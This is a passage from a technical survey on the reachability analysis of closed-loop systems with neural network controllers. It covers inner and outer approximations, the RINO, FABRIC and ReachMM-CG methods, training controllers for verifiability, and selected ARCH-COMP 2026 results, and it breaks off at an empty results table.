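The outer bound holds because f can change by at most M times the distance from the centre. For the inner bound, if m > 0, the derivative is continuous and never 0, so it keeps its sign. Then f either rises throughout X or falls throughout X, and it changes by at least mr on each side of the centre. Since f is continuous, it takes every value within mr of f(c). If m = 0, the inner interval is the single point f(c).

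For f(x) = x² - x on [2, 3], the value at the centre is f(2.5) = 3.75, the slope 2x - 1 lies between 3 and 5, and the radius is 0.5. The inner interval is therefore 3.75 ± 3 × 0.5 = [2.25, 5.25], and the outer one is 3.75 ± 5 × 0.5 = [1.25, 6.25]. The true range is [2, 6].

With several inputs, the sums Σmᵢrᵢ and ΣMᵢrᵢ replace mr and Mr, where mᵢ and Mᵢ bound the partial derivative with respect to input i. Tools usually compute only an interval [p, q] that contains f(c). The outer bound is then [p - ΣMᵢrᵢ, q + ΣMᵢrᵢ] and the inner one is [q - Σmᵢrᵢ, p + Σmᵢrᵢ], so uncertainty about f(c) widens the outer interval and narrows the inner one. If the inner interval's lower end exceeds its upper end, the inner approximation is empty.

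The formula uses only outer enclosures of f(c) and of the derivatives, so a tool that already computes those needs little else. Only the last step has to round inward instead of outward.

### What to enclose in each of the three cases

The theorem applies to any f with a continuous derivative. What changes is how the tool encloses the Jacobian, which is the matrix of partial derivatives:

- **One evaluation of the network.** By the chain rule, the Jacobian is the product of the weight matrices with the slopes of the activations in between. The slope of tanh(x) is 1 - tanh²(x), so enclosing each neuron's value also encloses its slope.
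- **A map applied k times.** The Jacobian is the product of k one-step Jacobians, each enclosed over the states that are possible at that step.
- **The flow of a closed loop.** The Jacobian J(t) with respect to the initial state solves its own differential equation, dJ/dt = A(t)J. Here A(t) is the derivative of the right-hand side with respect to the state, taken along the solution, and J starts as the identity matrix. A Taylor expansion in time encloses J in the same way as the state. Under sample-and-hold the equation has an extra term, because the held command depends on the state at the start of the period.

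RINO uses zonotopes for all of these enclosures.

We need a smooth network here, so we replace N in the running example with -2 tanh(x), which has the same slope at 0. Its slope on [-1, 1] lies between -2 and -0.84. The flow at time t within the first period is x + tN(x), with slope 1 + tN′(x). At the end of the period, t = 0.25, the map is x - 0.5 tanh(x), with slope between 0.5 and 0.79. The map sends the centre, 0, to 0, so the inner approximation is [-0.5, 0.5] and the outer enclosure is [-0.79, 0.79]. The true set is [-0.619, 0.619].

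### Robust ranges

We may want to know which states a system can reach regardless of the disturbance acting on it. Let w be the disturbance and let u contain the inputs we can choose, including the initial state. The robust range consists of every output z such that for every w there is a u with f(u, w) = z. The choice of u may depend on w, so this describes a controller that has access to w when it chooses u.

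Inputs we can choose widen the robust range, and disturbances narrow it. With one input of each kind, the inner radius is m_u r_u - M_w r_w and the outer radius is M_u r_u - m_w r_w. In the smooth running example, if a disturbance of magnitude up to 0.1 is added to the state at the end of the period, the inner radius is 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4. For each target state in [-0.4, 0.4] and each such disturbance, some initial state leads to the target.

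The product uw shows how loose the bounds can be. Let w lie in [3, 5] and u in [1, 3]. Reaching z requires u = z/w, which stays within [1, 3] for every w only if z lies in [5, 9]. The value at the centre is 8, the slope in u is w, and the slope in w is u. The outer bound is therefore 8 ± (5 - 1) = [4, 12], and the inner bound is 8 ± (3 - 3), a single point. *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (Goubault and Putot, 2021) uses a sharper version that bounds the slope in w only at the central value of u. Here that slope is 2, so the outer bound improves to [5, 11] and the inner bound to [7, 9].

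### From separate coordinates to a box

The theorem bounds one coordinate at a time. Outer ranges of separate coordinates combine into a box that contains every reachable state, but inner ranges generally do not combine into a box whose states are all reachable. For example, if x and y both equal ε, with ε in [-1, 1], each covers [-1, 1], but the pair covers only the diagonal x = y of the square. It never reaches (1, -1), because no single ε gives both x = 1 and y = -1.

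Goubault and Putot's repair uses robust ranges. Suppose f has two inputs, a and b, and two outputs. We assign a to the first output and b to the second, and compute two robust ranges:

- values z₁ that the first output can take for every b, by a suitable choice of a;
- values z₂ that the second output can take for every a, by a suitable choice of b.

For any z₁ and z₂ in these ranges, every b has a suitable a and every a has a suitable b. These choices map each pair (a, b) to a pair in the same box. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a box to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, a is the choice for b and b is the choice for a, so this input produces both z₁ and z₂. The box formed by the two robust ranges therefore lies inside the true image.

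With a and b in [-1, 1], the outputs 3a + b and a + 3b each range over [-4, 4]. The robust radius is 3 - 1 = 2, which proves that the image contains the square [-2, 2] × [-2, 2]. No larger square around the centre fits, because reaching the corner (2, -2) requires a = 1 and b = -1, which are both at the ends of their ranges.

With more inputs, there are many possible assignments. As a simple heuristic, Goubault and Putot recommend assigning each input to the output most sensitive to it.

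An upright box can also be the wrong shape. The outputs a + b and a - b fill a diamond, but both robust radii are 1 - 1 = 0. Multiplying f by the inverse of its central Jacobian turns the diamond into a square, and mapping the result back gives a skewed box, which here is exact. On a curved example in the 2021 paper, the method found a skewed box but no upright one, even though the inner range of each coordinate was ±0.38 and the outer range ±0.42.

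### Iterating the image or differentiating the iterated map

For a map g applied k times, a tool can compute an inner box for one step and use it as the start set for the next. This is sound because shrinking the start set cannot add outputs. Alternatively, the tool can differentiate the whole k-step map and apply the theorem once, from the original start set.

Iterating the image is faster, but it needs a non-empty box (upright or skewed) at every step, because an empty set has no successors. Differentiating the iterated map passes only outer enclosures from step to step, so its inner range can be empty at one step and non-empty at a later one.

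Goubault and Putot's 2021 paper compares the methods on systems without networks. In an epidemic model with three variables, iterating gave good inner sets for 60 steps in 0.05 seconds. When one variable started at exactly 0 instead of somewhere in [0, 0.1], the start set had no volume and only differentiating gave non-empty results, also in 0.05 seconds. In a five-variable model of how honeybees choose a nest site, iterating took 1.7 seconds for 1,500 steps and differentiating took 57. But the iterated inner set soon became empty and the iterated outer set widened sharply after 800 steps, while differentiating kept the inner and outer ranges close together.

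In the smooth running example, both methods give the same result. After ten steps the inner radius is 0.00098, the true radius 0.0014 and the outer radius 0.0033. Most of the gap comes from the first three steps, because the slope is almost constant once the states are near zero.

### Why inner sets become empty

An empty inner approximation says nothing about what the system reaches. It only means that the bounds were too loose to prove anything.

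An inner approximation can shrink to a single point when the derivative bound contains zero. For example, if we lengthen the control period of the smooth loop to 0.5, the map becomes x - tanh(x), whose slope tanh²(x) is 0 at the centre. The inner approximation is then just the point 0, although the true set is [-0.238, 0.238].

Splitting the start set into boxes only partly solves this, because the inner sets of the pieces can have gaps between them. Goubault and Putot instead divide the start set into nested rings around its centre, multiply the width of each ring by the lowest slope on it, and add up the results. With ten rings, the inner radius in this example rises from 0 to 0.21. At the original period of 0.25, ten rings raise the inner radius from 0.5 to 0.605 and lower the outer radius from 0.79 to 0.634. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of rings. However,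 the slope must keep the same sign from ring to ring, or the contributions would partly cancel.

Another option is a second-order expansion, which computes the range of the linear part and then allows for the quadratic remainder. For x³ + x² + x + 1 on [-0.25, 0.25], with interval arithmetic for the derivatives, this improves the inner range from [0.875, 1.125] to [0.859, 1.25]. The true range is [0.797, 1.328]. A second-order expansion isn't always better, though. In the smooth running example, it would reduce the inner radius after one step from 0.5 to 0.31.

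Remainders can also shrink the inner set until it is empty. The theorem subtracts the uncertainty about the centre from a radius that depends on the slope. A controller that pulls states together reduces this slope at every step, while each step adds new error. After ten steps of the smooth loop, an uncertainty of ±0.001 about the central trajectory would be enough to empty the inner set. The loops that converge fastest can therefore be the hardest to bound from inside, even though they are often the easiest to enclose from outside.

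Activations with corners also weaken inner approximations. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so if an input interval contains 0, the slope can only be bounded by [0, 1]. In the original running example, N′ is -2 times the sum of two such slopes. Treating them independently gives N′ ∈ [-4, 0], which bounds the slope of the one-period map by [0, 1]. Because this bound includes 0, the inner approximation is a single point, even though the true slope is 0.5 everywhere. RINO accepts only differentiable activations, and Goubault and Putot expect any extension to ReLU to add conservatism.

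### RINO's results

Goubault and Putot took their test problems from the evaluation of Verisig 2.0. The controllers use tanh or sigmoid activations, and many have three layers of 20 neurons. RINO used a fixed integration step of 0.05, except on Mountain Car, where the step was 1. Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN\* (a successor to ReachNN) used the settings from Verisig 2.0's published package. All three tools ran on the same laptop without a graphics processor.

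Verisig 2.0 took between 39 and 501 times as long as RINO. On adaptive cruise control, for instance, it took 3,829 seconds and RINO took 7.7. ReachNN\* took between 9 and 215 times as long on the problems it finished, but it ran out of memory on TORA and out of time on cruise control. The paper's text gives speed-ups of 13 to 638.5, which don't match its table. RINO's times include the inner approximations, which the other two tools don't compute.

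The outer enclosures from Verisig 2.0 were between 0.6 and 2.9 times as wide as RINO's, depending on the variable. Those from ReachNN\* ranged from about the same width to 14 times as wide. There is a more serious discrepancy, which the widths don't show, on TORA with the tanh controller. RINO's enclosure for the fourth state variable at the final time is [0.307, 0.332], and Verisig 2.0's is [0.492, 0.524]. These intervals don't overlap, so they can't both be valid for the same system. Either one tool has an error or the two analysed slightly different models.

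The inner ranges at the final time were much less uniform:

| Problem | Inner width as a share of outer width | Variables with an empty inner range |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, tanh | front car 100%; rear car's position 74% | rear car's speed and acceleration |
| TORA, tanh | x₁ 49%, x₂ 70% | x₃, x₄ |
| Mountain Car, discrete, sigmoid | position 51%, speed 50% | none |
| B1, sigmoid | x₁ 25% | x₂ |
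| B1, tanh | none | both |
| B3, tanh | x₁ 31% | x₂ |
| B4, tanh | x₂ 58% | x₁, x₃ |
| B2, B5 and continuous Mountain Car | none | all |

The front car's result is easy to explain because the network doesn't control the car and its equations are almost linear. Where the network does act, RINO often gives no inner range for at least one variable. Shortening the step to 0.01, which had widened B1's outer enclosure, also removed the only inner range B1 had with the sigmoid controller.

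A small share can mean that the outer enclosure is too large or that the inner approximation is too small. For x₁ in B1 with the sigmoid controller, simulated trajectories almost fill the outer enclosure, so most of the gap comes from the inner approximation. Goubault and Putot therefore have RINO report two further ratios, which compare the width of the simulated set with the widths of the inner and outer sets. These ratios help show which set is less accurate, but they are estimates because samples can miss the extremes.

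Finding an inner approximation for the two variables together is harder still, because after some time the states that B1 can reach lie almost on a curve in the plane. A curve has no area, so no box fits inside it, however accurate the method is. RINO's skewed boxes turn to follow the curve for the first few steps and then become empty.

Inner approximations can also take much more computation than outer ones. The quadcopter model took 6.3 seconds with the outer approximation alone and 996 seconds with the inner one included. The model has 14 state variables, so its full Jacobian has 196 entries, each with its own differential equation.

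### More general questions

A robust range involves one "for every" followed by one "there is". Many control problems alternate between these quantifiers more times. For example, a controller may have to fix its command before the disturbance is known, but still have some freedom in when the system reaches its target.

In 2023 Goubault and Putot extended the theorem to any number of alternations. For linear functions the result is exact. Inputs we can choose add to the set's radius, disturbances subtract from it, and the set is empty if the inputs chosen after a disturbance don't have enough range to compensate for it. For nonlinear functions, bounds on the derivatives again give an inner and an outer set.

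They return to the vehicle whose heading served as an example in the first section. It starts at a position x₀ in [-0.1, 0.1] and drives at speed 1 along the x-axis, with an unknown drift of up to 0.01 in either direction. A position counts as reachable if one choice of start and turning rate gets the vehicle there for every drift. At a fixed time, no position qualifies, because the vehicle's position depends on the drift. If the arrival time may be anything up to 0.5 and may depend on the drift, the reachable range is [-0.1, 0.595]. The upper end is 0.1 + 0.99 · 0.5, the farthest the vehicle is sure to get. The method gives an inner range of [-0.095, 0.590] and an outer range of [-0.1, 0.605].

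Mathematica can eliminate the quantifiers symbolically from a polynomial approximation of the problem, but it took about 25 seconds for x alone and ran out of time on all three state variables together. The interval method handled random linear problems with 2,000 variables and 1,000 quantifier alternations in 28 seconds, and a nonlinear motion-planning problem with 104 variables and 51 alternations in 149 seconds.

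Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot (2026), in *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control*, look for all x in a box that satisfy a condition with alternating quantifiers. Their algorithm tests whether every point in the box satisfies the condition or whether none does. If neither test succeeds, it halves the box and tests the halves, stopping when the pieces are narrower than a set limit. Pieces for which neither test has succeeded by then are left undecided.

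One of their examples is to find every x for which p² - (x - 1)(x - 2)(x - 3) lies within ±1/4 for all p in [0, 1/4]. The solutions form three separate intervals, near 1, 2 and 3. To test the box [17/18, 19/18], they treat x and p as disturbances and a value z within ±1/4 as a choice, then check whether, for every x and p, some z makes the expression minus z equal 0. At the centre this difference is 0.016. The choice of z gives a radius of 0.25, which x reduces by 0.130 and p by 0.063, so the inner range is about [-0.042, 0.073]. This range contains 0, so every x in the box is a solution.

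Halving only the x-boxes leaves about 6% of the domain undecided, however small the pieces become, because p still ranges over its whole interval. Splitting the ranges of the other variables helps, but variables we may choose need care. For every x in [-1, 1] there is a y in [-1, 1] with x + y = 0, but neither [-1, 0] nor [0, 1] contains such a y for every x. Goubault and colleagues therefore test for inclusion by fixing each choice at the midpoint of a small piece and splitting only the disturbances. To test for exclusion, they fix the disturbances at midpoints and split only the choices. With pieces 0.001 wide, this leaves 0.1% of the domain undecided after one second.

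The gain was larger for a three-segment robot arm, where the task is to find all points that the moving hand stays clear of. Without splitting the time variable, 93% of the domain remained undecided. Splitting it reduced this share to 9.2% in 5.3 seconds and to 0.8% in 291 seconds.

One worked example in the paper contains a slip. The goal is to find the starting positions from which the vehicle can reach [0.49, 1] within 0.5 time units under every drift, and the paper classifies all of [-0.1, 0] as failing. But a vehicle that starts at 0 always gets to at least 0.495, so only starts below -0.005 fail.

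None of the examples contains a neural network. The method needs only bounds on f and its derivatives, which RINO's enclosures of a smooth control loop could supply. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of free variables, so the method suits questions about a few variables at a time.

### Methods that don't use derivatives

Kochdumper and Althoff published a different approach for general nonlinear systems in 2020. They compute an outer enclosure of the reachable set and a separate enclosure of its boundary, then shrink the outer set until it lies within the boundary. Because they use polynomial zonotopes, the inner set can be non-convex.

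Enumerating the linear pieces of a ReLU network exactly also produces inner approximations. The tool computes the exact image of each piece, so the union of the images found so far is an inner approximation even if the tool stops early.

Two papers compute inner approximations for network loops by working backward from a target set to find initial states that certainly lead into it. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) first bounds each state variable by optimisation, which gives a box containing every state that could reach the target in one step. It then searches for the largest part of this box for which the outer enclosure of the next states lies inside the target. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) computes outer approximations of the set of states that may reach the target and inner approximations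 of the set of states that must reach it.

This approach works for the original running example, despite its ReLU neurons. Using linear bounds (α = 0.5), we can prove that one period maps [-r, r] into [-0.75r, 0.75r]. If the target is [-0.5, 0.5], every start in [-0.67, 0.67] is guaranteed to reach it, while the true set of starts that reach it is [-1, 1]. If the target is an unsafe set, each start in [-0.67, 0.67] is a proven violation.

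## Splitting sets, working backward, and training for verifiability

An inconclusive result often comes from a loose enclosure rather than an unsafe system. An engineer can split the initial set and analyse each piece, work backward from the unsafe states, or retrain the controller so that the closed-loop system is easier to enclose.

### Why smaller pieces help

Every initial state lies in at least one piece, so the union of the pieces' enclosures contains all reachable states. This union is usually smaller than a single enclosure computed from the whole initial set, because relaxations of the network and linearisations of the plant both get tighter as their input range narrows.

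In the running example, the linear relaxation of N on [-1, 1] has an error of ±1. If we cut the start set at 0, each ReLU is either active or inactive throughout each piece, so the relaxation is exact and stays exact in every later period. Cutting at 0.5 instead leaves an error of ±0.67 on the larger piece.

Smooth functions have no such ideal cut, but their errors shrink quickly. The zonotope rule for tanh has an error of ±0.34 on [-1, 1], and at most ±0.045 on each quarter of that interval. Linearising the drag equation around x = 1 leaves an error of up to 0.01 if x varies by 0.1, and 0.0025 if it varies by 0.05. For a network with Lipschitz constant L on a box with longest side w, *ReachNN* bounds the error of a Bernstein polynomial with degrees d₁, …, dₙ by

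(L/2) · w · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₙ),

so halving every side of the box halves the bound.

Splitting is a poor substitute for preserving the link between state and command. In the running example, interval arithmetic widens each piece by 50% per period, however small the piece is. We would need more than 1,000 pieces to match the radius of 0.056 that linear bounds (α = 0.5) give after ten periods without splitting.

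### How many pieces, and of which variables

Cutting each of d variables into k parts gives kᵈ pieces, so halving all 12 state variables of a quadrotor gives 4,096. Tools therefore cut only a few variables. In the 2026 competition's quadrotor problem, six of the 12 variables start with a range of values. Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach cut three of them into eight parts and one into two. That still made 1,024 pieces, and the proof took 3,466 seconds.

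A tighter method needs fewer pieces. For TORA with a ReLU controller, CROWN-Reach used 12 pieces and took 2.9 seconds, while JuliaReach used 240 and took 66 seconds. JuliaReach analysed its pieces one after another, although they are independent and could be analysed in parallel.

Graphics processors are well suited to splitting sets. In a test from *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, cutting the start set into eight pieces reduced the volume of the computed set from 91.9 to 27.6, while the running time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. The gains can shrink as more pieces are added, however. For the ten-joint arm, 64 pieces removed 42% of the excess width in one direction, and 512 pieces removed 54%.

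The choice of variables to split can matter more than the number of pieces. In the long quadrotor runs, splitting only roll, pitch and yaw, into eight pieces in total, reduced the share of computed sets that became infinite from 42% to 24%. The median volume of the sets that stayed finite, relative to simulation, fell from 18.6 to 6.2. These angles enter the equations of motion through sines, cosines and tangents, where a linear approximation is least accurate.

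### Cutting only where the set grows

An even split spends as much work on pieces that would have shrunk anyway as on pieces that grow. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* describes an algorithm, ReachMM-CG, that cuts a box only when the box is about to become too wide. It encloses the states in boxes with moving faces, adapted to sample-and-hold. In each control period it does the following:

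1. Run CROWN on the current box to get linear bounds on the network.
2. Follow the box for a fraction of the period, such as a tenth, and measure the factor C by which its width changes.
3. Extrapolate to the end of the period. For a tenth of the period, the estimated factor is C¹⁰.
4. If the estimated width exceeds a limit set by the user, return to the start of the period, halve the box in every state variable, and treat each part in the same way.
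5. Otherwise, follow the box to the end of the period.

The cuts stay in place for later periods, so the partition gets finer as the analysis goes on.

The user also sets two maximum depths. Down to the first depth, the tool runs CROWN on each new part. Between the first and the second, it reuses the linear bounds of the larger box around each part, which still hold, and only integrates the plant again. With two state variables and depths of 2 and 6, the tool can follow up to 4,096 boxes but needs at most 16 CROWN runs per period once the cuts are in place.

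An error bound in the same paper, proved for continuous feedback, explains why there are two depths. The distance from a true trajectory to the faces of the box is at most the sum of three terms, which come from the box's initial width, the gap in the network's bounds, and the disturbance. The first term changes like e^(ct), where c is the loop's contraction rate, so it grows if c is positive and decays if c is negative. Integrating smaller boxes reduces the first term, but only new CROWN runs reduce the second.

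The running example has only the second kind of error. If we cut [-1, 1] at 0 but keep the old bounds, N(x) ∈ -2x + [-1, 1], the two halves map to [-0.75, 0.25] and [-0.25, 0.75]. Their union is [-0.75, 0.75], the same as without the cut. Recomputing the bounds on each half gives the exact answer, [-0.5, 0.5].

On a vehicle model with four state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons, the algorithm gave these results, with boxes cut to a depth of at most 2:

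| Depth of CROWN runs | Cuts | Time (seconds) | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | even, at the start | 1.85 | 1.99 |
| 1 | adaptive | 1.58 | 1.69 |
| 2 | even, at the start | 4.27 | 0.80 |
| 2 | adaptive | 3.33 | 0.79 |

Adaptive cutting saved 15 to 22% of the time. The second level of CROWN runs halved the volume but doubled the time. On the double integrator, the algorithm's finer setting took 0.83 seconds and gave a final set of area 0.0075, compared with 3.1 seconds and 0.010 for Reach-LP with 16 parts.

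The algorithm halves a box in every variable at once, so one split produces 16 parts for the vehicle and would produce 4,096 for a quadrotor. For plants of that size, a tool would have to split along one or two selected variables at a time.

### Working backward from the target

A forward set has to contain every path the system might take. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that passes above or below an obstacle, depending on where it starts. A single convex forward set covers both paths and the obstacle between them, so the result is inconclusive. Backward analysis instead encloses the states that lead to the obstacle. If this enclosure doesn't touch the start set, the robot is safe.

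Going backward is fairly simple for systems without networks, but a network usually has no inverse. ReLU outputs 0 for every negative input, so an output of 0 could come from a negative input of any size. A weight matrix can also be singular, so that it sends different inputs to the same output.

Rober and colleagues work backward from the target without inverting the network. They first compute the states from which some permitted command would lead to the target, which requires only the plant and the limits on the command. Then they analyse the network forward over that region with standard tools, and keep the states from which the network's possible commands lead to the target. Loose command limits make the result loose, because the network must then be enclosed over a large region.

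*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, from March 2026, does not need limits on the command. It starts with the whole operating region and shrinks it repeatedly. In each round, mixed-integer programs find the lowest and highest value of each state variable from which the system could enter the target. These values form a box, and the next round repeats the calculation inside that box, where the plant's nonlinear functions are easier to enclose. The process stops when the box's volume hardly changes, or after ten rounds. An earlier method did the same for linear plants, using CROWN.

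Suppose the target in the running example is [0.4, 0.6] and the operating region is [-2, 2]. With the zonotope relaxation of each ReLU, the first round gives [-0.2, 2] and the second gives about [0.62, 1.38]. All remaining states are positive, so the bounds are exact and the third round gives the true answer, [0.8, 1.2].

This set is twice as wide as the target, because a loop that halves distances going forward doubles them going backward. Any error in a backward set doubles too, so it makes sense to take only a few steps backward for loops that pull states together.

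### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC divides the horizon into forward steps from the start set and backward steps from the target, with at least three quarters of them forward. To prove that the system avoids the unsafe states, FABRIC checks that no forward set touches them and that the last forward set contains no state that may reach them in the remaining steps. To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC checks that the last forward set lies inside an inner approximation of the states certain to reach the goal.

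FABRIC offers three ways to find this inner approximation:

- **SHARP** shrinks the backward enclosure towards its centre, by a separate factor for each variable, until the forward enclosure of the result lies inside the goal. It needs many forward analyses.
- **CRISP** samples points, keeps those that certainly reach the goal, and fits the largest box inside their convex hull.
- **CLEAN** finds the largest box that contains none of the failed samples. It can handle sets with holes but needs integer variables.

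The boxes from CRISP and CLEAN may still contain states that miss the goal, so a forward analysis has to check them. Of the three methods compared, CRISP found the largest boxes on eight of nine test problems. With medium-sized controllers, it took about 9 seconds on TORA and 5,724 seconds on an attitude control problem with six state variables.

On the same attitude control problem, shrinking the region in rounds reduced the volume of the enclosure for five backward steps from 25,700 after one round to 125. The extra rounds increased the time from 91 to 1,060 seconds. An earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP, took 1,903 seconds and gave an enclosure of volume 373,000. Its enclosures were loose partly because it often ran out of time on problems like this one.

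The gain from combining the two directions is less consistent. These are the times, in seconds, for the medium-sized controllers:

| Problem | Forward only | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, unsafe states | FABRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Unicycle | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Attitude control | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |

A single forward run is enough to answer both questions, so the fair comparison is between the first and last columns of times. FABRIC took half as long as the forward method on the unicycle problem, and was 3.7 times as fast with a controller twice as large. It was slower on the other two problems. The unicycle problem has the longest horizon, at 50 steps, and FABRIC worked backward for only three of them.

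FABRIC accepts only ReLU controllers. It models each time step by Euler's formula, so its proofs apply to the discretised loop and not necessarily to the physical plant.

### Training a controller that is easier to enclose

Two controllers that behave identically can differ in how hard they are to verify. Suppose we add two neurons to the running example that both compute ReLU(x), with output weights 5 and -5. Their outputs cancel exactly, so the commands stay the same, but the linear relaxation gives each neuron its own error, and these errors add up. The error on [-1, 1] rises from ±1 to ±3.5, and the computed set grows by 37.5% per period instead of shrinking by 25%. Ordinary training doesn't remove such a pair, because it has no effect on performance.

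One remedy is to penalise the network's Lipschitz constant during training. Tools usually estimate this constant from the norms of the weight matrices, so in practice the penalty keeps the weights small. The penalty also reduces ReachNN's error bound, which is proportional to the Lipschitz constant.

In a feedback loop, however, smaller weights can make the computed set larger. If we reduce the output weights of the original running example from 2 to 1, L halves, but the true set shrinks by only 25% per period instead of 50%. After ten periods, the computed radius (α = 0.5) is 0.26 instead of 0.056. The enclosure is less conservative, at 4.7 times the true radius instead of 58 times, but it is larger, and whether it touches an unsafe state depends on its size.

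Penalising the enclosure itself takes both effects into account. Let the two original neurons have output weights -g and g, and let the cancelling pair have weights v and -v, with v at least 0. For g up to 4, the computed radius after one period is

1 - g/8 + v/8.

The derivative of the radius is -1/8 with respect to g and 1/8 with respect to v, so gradient descent on the radius strengthens the useful feedback and removes the redundant pair.

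For a real network, automatic differentiation can supply these derivatives if the whole reachability computation consists of operations it can handle. Both immrax and DiffReach run in JAX for this reason, among others. In DiffReach, the training loss is

prediction or tracking error + λ log(1 + V),

where V adds up the widths of the computed sets over all state variables and time steps, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The logarithm keeps the gradients stable when V varies by orders of magnitude. Early in training the sets can be so large that the gradients are useless, so training starts with a horizon of one step and lengthens it gradually. The radius of the start set moves the other way, from a larger value down to the intended one.

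Set-based reinforcement learning builds the sets into the learning algorithm. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from a standard design with two networks. The actor is the controller, and the critic estimates how good a command is in a given state. Their method works as follows:

1. Represent the uncertain state as a zonotope and propagate it through the actor, which gives a zonotope of commands.
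2. Store both zonotopes, in place of the usual single state and command.
3. Propagate the pair through the critic, keeping the symbols that state and command share.
4. Train the critic with a loss that has two parts. An accuracy term compares the centre of the critic's output set with the target value, and a robustness term accounts for the spread of the set.
5. Train the actor with a gradient computed from the whole set.

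The actor thus learns from its response to a whole neighbourhood of states instead of one state at a time.

### The navigation benchmark

The competition includes a benchmark designed to measure how much such training helps a verifier. A robot has a position (x, y), a heading θ and a speed v, which obey

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = u₁ and dv/dt = u₂.

The controller sets u₁ and u₂, both between -1 and 1, every 0.2 seconds. The robot starts at rest with heading 0 and with x and y each in [2.9, 3.1]. It must stay out of the square [1, 2] × [1, 2] for six seconds and be inside [-0.5, 0.5] × [-0.5, 0.5] at the end.

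There are two controllers with the same architecture, two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output. Standard reinforcement learning produced one, and set-based training produced the other. Sasaki and colleagues report the following results:

| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified in 411.6 seconds, with recursive splitting | verified in 2.3 seconds |
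| CROWN-Reach | verified in 134.9 seconds, 640 pieces | verified in 22.5 seconds, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | not verified | verified in 7.6 seconds |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no result reported | verified in 32.6 seconds, 225 pieces |

CORA was about 180 times as fast on the set-trained controller. CROWN-Reach was only six times as fast there, although it needed 25 pieces, about a twenty-fifth as many. It runs its pieces in parallel, and the test server had 64 cores, so many were probably idle.

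Set-based training appears to help tools other than CORA, even though CORA's developers helped create the method and both the method and CORA use zonotopes. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, which enclose the plant with Taylor models, also did much better on the set-trained controller. But the benchmark compares only one pair of networks on one task, and two networks from the same training method can differ in how hard they are to verify, so the exact ratios are weak evidence about other controllers.

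### What the training may cost

CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that both navigation controllers, including the set-trained one, complete the task. The competition report doesn't compare how well they drive, such as how much control effort they use. The DiffReach paper does compare performance, on a quadrotor and on a robot pushing a T-shaped object. Over 1,000 random start sets, training with the penalty gave much tighter enclosures and only slightly worse prediction or tracking.

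The loss could be larger on tasks that need abrupt decisions. A robot that passes an obstacle on whichever side is closer needs a controller whose command changes sharply between nearby states. A penalty on the width of the reachable set discourages such sharp changes and may lead to a controller that always passes on the same side. That controller is much easier to verify with convex forward sets, but some of its routes are longer.

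However, less sensitive controllers can perform better under disturbances. In DiffReach's tests, all controllers and planners did about equally well when disturbances were small. When disturbances were large, ordinary planning with ordinarily trained models failed much more often than planning with the specially trained models and their reachable sets, especially for the quadrotor. Both the planner and the training differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

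Training also takes more computation, because every update has to propagate sets as well as points. The penalty makes the enclosures small on the start sets used in training, but a verifier still has to prove that the finished controller meets the requirement for the specified start set and horizon.

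## What current tools prove on shared benchmarks

Since 2019, developers of tools for neural network control loops have compared them each year in a category of ARCH-COMP, the competition of a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. The category complements VNN-COMP, which tests networks without a plant. Sasaki and colleagues published the results of the eighth edition on 3 July 2026. The four participating tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, ran on the same server, which had a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. Its specification lists no graphics processor, although CROWN-Reach and immrax can use one.

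The 12 benchmarks contained 23 problems in total, because some had several controllers or starting conditions. For each problem, a tool could report that it had verified the requirement, falsified it (found a violation), or reached no conclusion.

### How a tool proves a violation

A simulation that enters an unsafe region is strong evidence of a violation but not a proof, because an ordinary solver doesn't bound its error. CORA therefore simulates random runs first and, if one breaks the requirement, takes that run's initial state as the whole start set and encloses the trajectory with its usual set-based method. If the enclosure lies entirely outside the permitted region at some moment, the true state does too, which proves the violation.

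An outer enclosure can normally prove only safety, but from a single starting point it can also prove a violation. There is then just one true state at each moment, and it must lie in the enclosure, so if the whole enclosure is outside the limit, the state is too. Suppose the state in the running example must be at most 0.49 after one period. From the full start set, even the exact enclosure, [-0.5, 0.5], is inconclusive because part of it is within the limit. From x₀ = 1 alone, each ReLU is either active or inactive, so the enclosure is 0.5 plus or minus a tiny rounding error. All of it exceeds 0.49, which proves the violation.

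JuliaReach uses the same check from an initial state that its developers choose, such as the corner of the initial set with the highest values. On an airplane model with 12 state variables, it proved a violation within seven control periods. These checks need little computation because a set that starts as a point stays small even with coarse settings. For one double-pendulum controller, JuliaReach proved a violation in 0.4 seconds with a tolerance of 0.01, whereas proving that another controller for the pendulum meets its requirement took 14 minutes and a tolerance of 10⁻⁹.

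CROWN-Reach reports violations based on plain simulations, which is less rigorous. This did not affect the outcomes in 2026, since CORA reported the same seven violations. Five of them were in a discrete-time benchmark, where rounding is the only source of simulation error.

If a falsification search finds no violation, that does not prove that none exists. For this reason, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists falsification among the methods that give weaker guarantees than verification.

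### Results in 2026

These are selected results from Sasaki and colleagues, with times in seconds. A dash means that the tool's developers reported no result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax (continuous feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
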